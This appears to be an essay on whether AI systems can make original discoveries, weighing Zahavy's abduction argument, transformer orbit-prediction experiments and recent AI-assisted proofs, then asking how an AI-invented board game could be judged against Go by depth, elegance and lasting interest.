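Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the obstacle is more basic. *LLMs can't jump*, his January 2026 paper, uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what follows from a rule. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases. Abduction proposes a new hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but calls them "structurally incapable" of the abduction behind general relativity.

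He argues that induction could not have led to the theory because Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A system that tries to reduce its prediction errors would have had little reason to revise its theory of space and time when an unseen planet would explain the anomaly more simply.

Much of the work that followed Einstein's physical assumptions could have been done by deduction. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model, given those assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

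Zahavy thinks the equivalence principle, an assumption behind general relativity, came from imagined physical sensation. A language model has only text and no experience of falling, so he proposes giving AI a simulated world where it can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

Zahavy is right that general relativity did not come from a large set of unexplained measurements. But "structurally incapable" is a much stronger claim, and his paper contains no experiment to support it. Einstein's account of his own thinking shows that imagining a sensation was one way to reach the idea. Another thinker might have reached it from the written arguments of physicists, which a historical language model has. Zahavy himself says that an AI searching the literature for contradictions could notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. It would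 not need an anomalous measurement to do so.

The test that Hassabis proposed is also an imperfect check of Zahavy's argument, because a complete corpus up to 1911 already includes the equivalence principle. The later step to curved spacetime needed new assumptions too, but much of the remaining work is deduction, which Zahavy thinks a model could do. If he is right, a strong model might pass the 1911 version without making the jump that matters most to him. A cutoff before 1907 would test his claim better.

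### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Zahavy supports his view of induction with the orbital-mechanics experiment by Mullainathan and his colleagues. Science and Technology Daily dates the experiment to July 2026, but the paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), came out a year earlier.

The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict each next position. The model had 109 million parameters, and its training data included no physics texts. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

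They then trained the same model a little further, to predict the force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics on the way to predicting orbits, this should have been easy, since the force depends only on the two masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> and the distance *r* between them:

*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>

The force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to find a formula that fit them, and itGave a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which leaves out distance. As a check, they ran the same procedure with a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law all five times.

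The researchers fitted formulas to the transformer's bad predictions, and the disagreement between the formulas is evidence that the transformer had no general law. It did not propose five theories of gravity itself, as summaries of the experiment can suggest. The experiment supports Zahavy's narrower point that a system can predict very well without finding the mechanism. It is much weaker evidence about language models, which have also learned from arguments and explanations. Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, on a small version of the force task. Most of the results were poor, but the researchers had not told the models that the numbers were forces.

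Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the failure depended on design choices. The original model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it began training with no information about which positions were close together. They gave their transformer ordinary numbers instead and added small errors to its training data, so it learned to recover from its own mistakes. This model then predicted orbits well, but by fitting ellipses to the whole path, as Kepler had done.

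Finally, the researchers let the model see only the two most recent positions, which are enough to work out the next one from Newton's laws but not to trace an ellipse. They could then read the force from the network's internal activity almost exactly (*R*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match), compared with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.9 when the model could see 100 positions.

This weakens any claim that transformers cannot represent a physical law. It does not show a transformer discovering a law unaided, because the researchers chose the restriction knowing what Newton's equations look like, and knew which quantity to search for inside the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network never wrote the equation down. The version that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's description over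 Newton's. That is good evidence for Zahavy's view that prediction error is a poor guide to deeper theories.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

The strongest evidence against a low estimate of AI's originality comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Paul Erdős proposed the conjecture in 1946 as a limit on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, for a given number of points in a plane.

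In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Computers have checked every step of the proof.

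These results involve more than deduction. A finished proof is deductive, but finding one usually requires guessing which intermediate idea would make the problem manageable, and that guess resembles abduction. Mullainathan, whose orbital experiment Zahavy cites, regards the Erdős result as real conceptual progress. According to Science and Technology Daily, he says the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search, though it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The result also went against what Erdős had expected, so the model did more than confirm an accepted view.

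Zahavy can accept all this without giving up his main claim, because he limits his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences. He says that mathematics also needs abduction, but that it may work from abstract structures instead of physical experience. The 2026 results still make it harder to argue that a language model cannot form any useful new concept. His remaining claim is about physics, and nobody has tested it with a strong model that doesn't already know the answer.

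The results bear most directly on the later part of Einstein's work. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might well find the equations of general relativity if someone supplied the equivalence principle and asked for a theory of gravity based on curved spacetime. They provide less evidence about whether it would have sought such a theory unprompted. Erdős and Riemann had stated their conjectures precisely, and generations of mathematicians had agreed they were worth settling. In 1907, however, few physicists thought Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing.

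A mathematical system also gets clearer feedback, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. No program could have confirmed in 1915 that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and a new theory may at first explain only a little more than the old one. Mullainathan suggests that researchers judge AI scientists on how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as on how accurately they predict.

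In July 2026 Shalyt and colleagues listed examples of AI discoveries in physics. They gave several examples of new solutions and new laws, but put only a question mark under new mathematical frameworks, the category in which they place general relativity. A candidate for that category would be a concept or conjecture that an AI came up with and that physicists or mathematicians then found worth years of study. A proof of an old conjecture would not be enough by itself.

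## How to judge an invented game against Go

Unlike the relativity test, the game test has no known answer to check against. Judges would have to decide for themselves whether an invented game is as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, and Hassabis has not explained how. In *Can AI create a new game*, Mike Loukides (2017) met the same difficulty when he challenged researchers to build a program that could invent a game as interesting as chess or Go. He would have accepted something on the level of checkers or Othello, but not an obvious variation on an existing game. He didn't know how anyone would train such a program. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, but beating people at an invented game wouldn't show that the game is any good.

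### Depth as a ladder of skill

The number of positions in Go, 10<sup>170</sup>, is a poor guide to its depth. If two players followed the rules of Go but tossed a coin at the end to decide the winner, their game would have as many positions as Go, but they could not learn to get better at winning it.

A better measure is the number of skill levels among a game's players. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) defines a game's depth as the number of players in the longest line in which each player wins at least 60% of games against the next.

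For games with Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, anyone can estimate this from the ratings. If the stronger of two players has an expected score of *P*, with a draw counting as half a win, the difference between their ratings is

*D* = 400 log<sub>10</sub>[*P*/(1 − *P*)]

A player with an expected score of 75% against another is rated 400 log<sub>10</sub> 3, or about 191 points, higher. If the best player is rated 3,000 points above a beginner, there are 3,000/191, or about 16, such steps between them. With a 60% threshold, each step is only 70 points and the same range contains about 43 steps, so comparisons between games must use the same threshold. Cauwet and colleagues list depths of at least 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers and 1 for poker. They drew on several rating scales and some older estimates, so the order of the games is more reliable than the numbers.

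A new game has no rated players, but software can supply them. A tester can train a program by self-play, save copies at different stages of training and enter them in a tournament, which may take days. The tester no longer has to write the software for each game by hand. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* describes a 2026 system that turned plain-language rules for 360 games into working simulators.

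A game's measured depth depends on which players are tested. Cauwet and colleagues point out that the game "who was born first?" would count as extremely deep. Even in Go, weak programs could fake a long ladder of skill levels by spelling out a number with their first stones and resigning to any opponent with a lower number. Testers should therefore admit only players that are trying to win.

Match length can also distort the measure. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, an online essay, gives the example of "deca-chess", a match of ten chess games won by whoever wins more of them. If there are no draws, a player who wins 60% of single games would score about 73% in these matches. The ladder would have roughly two and a half times as many steps, although the players would be no better at chess. Comparing games over equal playing time, such as the three or four hours in Hassabis's 2022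 brief, would remove this advantage. Chance shortens the ladder by hiding differences in skill. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) offers a statistical model that estimates luck and depth separately.

Many levels of skill are no use in a game if people can't learn to reach them. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) describes an interesting game as one in which players keep learning new strategies at a steady rate, and a dull one as having only strategies that are too hard to learn. A tournament between programs can show whether there is more than one way to play well, but not where people would get stuck. According to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), the games people play combine a clear order of skill with many styles that counter one another, and the variety of styles shrinks near the highest level of skill.

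### Elegance and the length of the rules

The length of a game's rules is the simplest measure of its elegance, but it has to be weighed against depth, because tic-tac-toe has shorter rules than Go and is a shallower game. Of two equally deep games, the one with shorter rules is more elegant.

Comparing games by the length of their rules in a programming language can be unfair to original games. If the language has a built-in command for capturing stones by surrounding them, as in Go, that rule takes two words, while a new kind of capture might take twenty lines. A fairer method would be to write the rules in plain language and time how long newcomers take to learn to play without mistakes. A tester could then check whether the game meets Hassabis's five-minute limit.

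A purist might want to remove at least one of Go's rules, the ko rule. It forbids a move that restores the previous position, because two players could otherwise recapture the same stones forever. Browne notes in *Evolutionary Game Design* that one computer-invented game uses Go's capture on a hexagonal grid and works well without this rule. An invented game could therefore be more elegant than Go in some respects but much less deep.

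### Worth to players

"Worthy of study" is the hardest condition to measure because it depends on what people do over many years. Good signs would be that people keep playing without being paid, strong players still find new strategies, and people want to read books about the game.

AI could help discard bad drafts before people see them. In *MeepleLM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a virtual playtester that imitates how different kinds of players react. But *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared how much fun people and models expected 121 games to be, and found that more sophisticated models did not consistently agree better with people. For some games, people's own judgments split into two groups. First impressions are also only weak evidence of whether anyone will still want to study a game after ten years.

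### Ludi and Yavalath

Computers have been inventing games for years, but people have usually supplied the building blocks, picked the best games, or both. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore compares design systems partly by how much of a game's structure they start with.

The best-known early system is Ludi, which the computer scientist Cameron Browne used in 2007 to breed board games. Browne had programmed every rule that Ludi could use. Ludi combined the rules of two parent games, made random changes and then played the resulting game against itself. It rejected games that usually ended in draws, favoured one side or were too short or too long. It scored the rest on qualities such as drama, which was high when the eventual winner had spent several moves in a losing position. *Rules and mechanics*, a textbook chapter by Nelson, Togelius, Browne and colleagues,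 reports that Ludi produced 1,389 games in a week, of which 19 were playable.

Browne compared Ludi's 57 measures with people's rankings of a set of test games. None of the measures based only on the written rules proved useful. This supports the game designer Raph Koster's concern in *Depth and Design* that researchers might develop a full grammar of games and still not know what depth is.

Ludi's most successful game is Yavalath. Players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. A player who makes four in a row wins, but one who makes three in a row before that loses. A player can therefore threaten to make four to force the opponent into a block that completes a losing three. The publisher Nestorgames released Yavalath in 2009, and it later ranked 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games on BoardGameGeek, a website where players rate games. Browne reports that it inspired human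 designers to invent at least six games around the same idea.

A newer listing, Board Game Matcher's *Yavalath*, gives the game an average rating of 7.1 and ranks it 6,942nd among board games of all kinds. The two rankings cover different lists, so the difference between them is not evidence of a decline. Together, they show that Yavalath is a good ten-minute game with a far smaller following than Go.

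Ludi and its human playtesters both ranked another game first, Ndengrod, which combines five in a row with Go's method of capture. Nelson and colleagues consider Ndengrod deeper than Yavalath, but its rules are harder for beginners and it has remained less popular. Players may not favour the deepest game, which is one reason to judge depth and elegance separately.

### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

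Hassabis has worked on a related problem. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik (2020) studied nine small changes to the rules of chess. One abolished castling, the move that takes the king to safety. Another, called Torpedo, let pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board.

For each set of rules, the researchers trained a new copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's more general successor, entirely by self-play. It then played 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. At the slower speed, White scored 54.0% in Torpedo and 50.8% in ordinary chess, so moving first is a bigger advantage in Torpedo. Tomašev and colleagues estimate that the method can simulate decades of human play within a day.

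People, not AlphaZero, chose the nine rule changes. Chess players had already proposed most of them under other names, and the researchers relied on Kramnik to assess the quality of play. The study shows that AI can greatly speed up the testing of rules, but it provides no evidence that AI can think of good ones.

### Language models as designers

In *GAVEL* (2024), Todd, Piette and colleagues replaced Ludi's random changes with a language model's suggestions. They trained the model on 574 existing games, written in a successor to Ludi's language, to fill in a missing part of a game's rules. Starting from 14 other games, one run produced 185 new variations, 130 of which met the minimum standards for play.

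GAVEL measured a game's depth by how often a program that looked ahead beat one that moved at random, over ten games. A perfect score shows only that the game has at least one level of skill above random play. Todd and colleagues say that meeting their measures is "far from *sufficient*" evidence that a game is interesting, and they relied on human experts to pick out the best games. One of the experts' choices was YavaGo, in which five in a row wins, four in a row loses and players capture as in Go. Ludi had already produced Ndengrod, which combines five in a row with capture as in Go.

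*Mortar* (Nasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a full ladder. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to write new mechanics for simple video games within a code template and graphics that the researchers supplied. Five computer players of known strength then played each game, which scored well if the stronger players finished ahead. Ten people compared six of the games in three pairs. They preferred the higher-scoring game in two pairs, but clearly preferred the lower-scoring one in the third. The study is too small to settle how well the measure works, but it shows how a system trained to maximise skill differences could produce games that people don't want to play.

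More recent projects often use invented games to test or train AI. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence*, had a language model write and program new games, then tested other models against opponents that had learned the games by self-play. In October 2026, *GameSmith* used GPT-5 to design games, but researchers had fixed their basic form with three templates. One template required players to take turns placing marks on a grid and games to end within about 50 moves. Its prompt also suggested promising mechanics, including connection goals and ways to capture.

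A limit of 50 moves would exclude Go, which usually takes well over 100 on a full-size board. GAVEL also stopped games after 50 moves per player and counted them as draws. Such limits reduce the computing needed for testing, but they mean that these projects do not show what a leading model could do with Hassabis's open-ended task.

A designer also has to foresee how people will play. Julian Togelius, who worked on GAVEL and Mortar, and his colleagues argue in a 2026 paper, summarised in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, that AI still struggles with unfamiliar video games. AI does better at small strategy games. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), researchers assembled new games from their own library of parts and worked out perfect play for 27 of them. On the easiest third of the games, leading models chose an optimal move 98% of the time.

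### One inventor against many centuries

Go has no known single inventor. *The world this wiki*, a machine-written digest of *The Economist*, dates its invention in China to some 2,500 years ago and says that its modern form owes much to Japan. Hassabis defends the relativity test on the grounds that one human being discovered relativity, so his defence is weaker for Go. He can still say that human brains together produced Go, but then one machine would have to equal the work of many generations to pass the test.

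Self-play could partly replace the centuries of play that refined Go. A system could test thousands of drafts and revise the rules after each round, much faster than human players did. It can't as easily reproduce people's taste, which generations of players also relied on to decide which versions were worth passing on.

### When is a game only a variant?

Every current language model has been trained on text about Go. If one proposes Go on a hexagonal board, it has changed a great game rather than invented one. Testers could remove Go and related games from the training data, much as a knowledge cutoff removes relativity, but they would also have to remove centuries of writing that mentions Go.

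An overly strict rule against variants would exclude most human invention. Modern chess developed from older games in which the queen and bishop were much weaker. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process*, Collins, Todd and colleagues (2025) analysed games by 484 people, each of whom had just seen 11 simple grid games. Many reused what they had seen. Nineteen proposed five in a row on a 10-by-10 board, and only 4.8% of participants used a goal based on making a shape, such as an L or a plus sign, which none of the examples had included. Participants only had to spend a minute on the task and earned nothing extra for a good game, so the study describes casual inventors rather than gifted designers. It still suggests that judges should consider how much a new game adds rather than whether its parts are familiar.

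Matches between strong Go players and people who have never played Go can help show whether an invented game differs from Go, provided both groups have equal experience with the new game. If the Go players win easily, the new game probably depends on much the same skills. If their advantage is small, it has its own strategy to learn, even if both games use black and white stones.

### Agreeing on a pass mark

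No one has set a pass mark for the game-invention test, and a developer who sets one after seeing the game could make almost any decent game pass. Judges could prevent this by agreeing on the requirements before the system starts. They might require as many levels of skill as Go has over the same playing time, no more than a small advantage for the first player, and rules that newcomers can learn in five minutes. The system should also submit only one game, because if experts choose the best of 130 games, they deserve part of the credit.

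To assess whether the game is worth studying, the judges could publish it without naming its inventor, alongside new games by human designers. Otherwise, people might study it only because a famous AI had made it. Comparing it with games of the same age would also be fairer than comparing it with Go, which has centuries of teaching and literature behind it. After five or ten years, the judges could see which games people still played and whether the best players were still improving. A system could meet the first requirements within weeks, but any verdict that its game was "as worthy of study as Go" would have to remain provisional for much longer.
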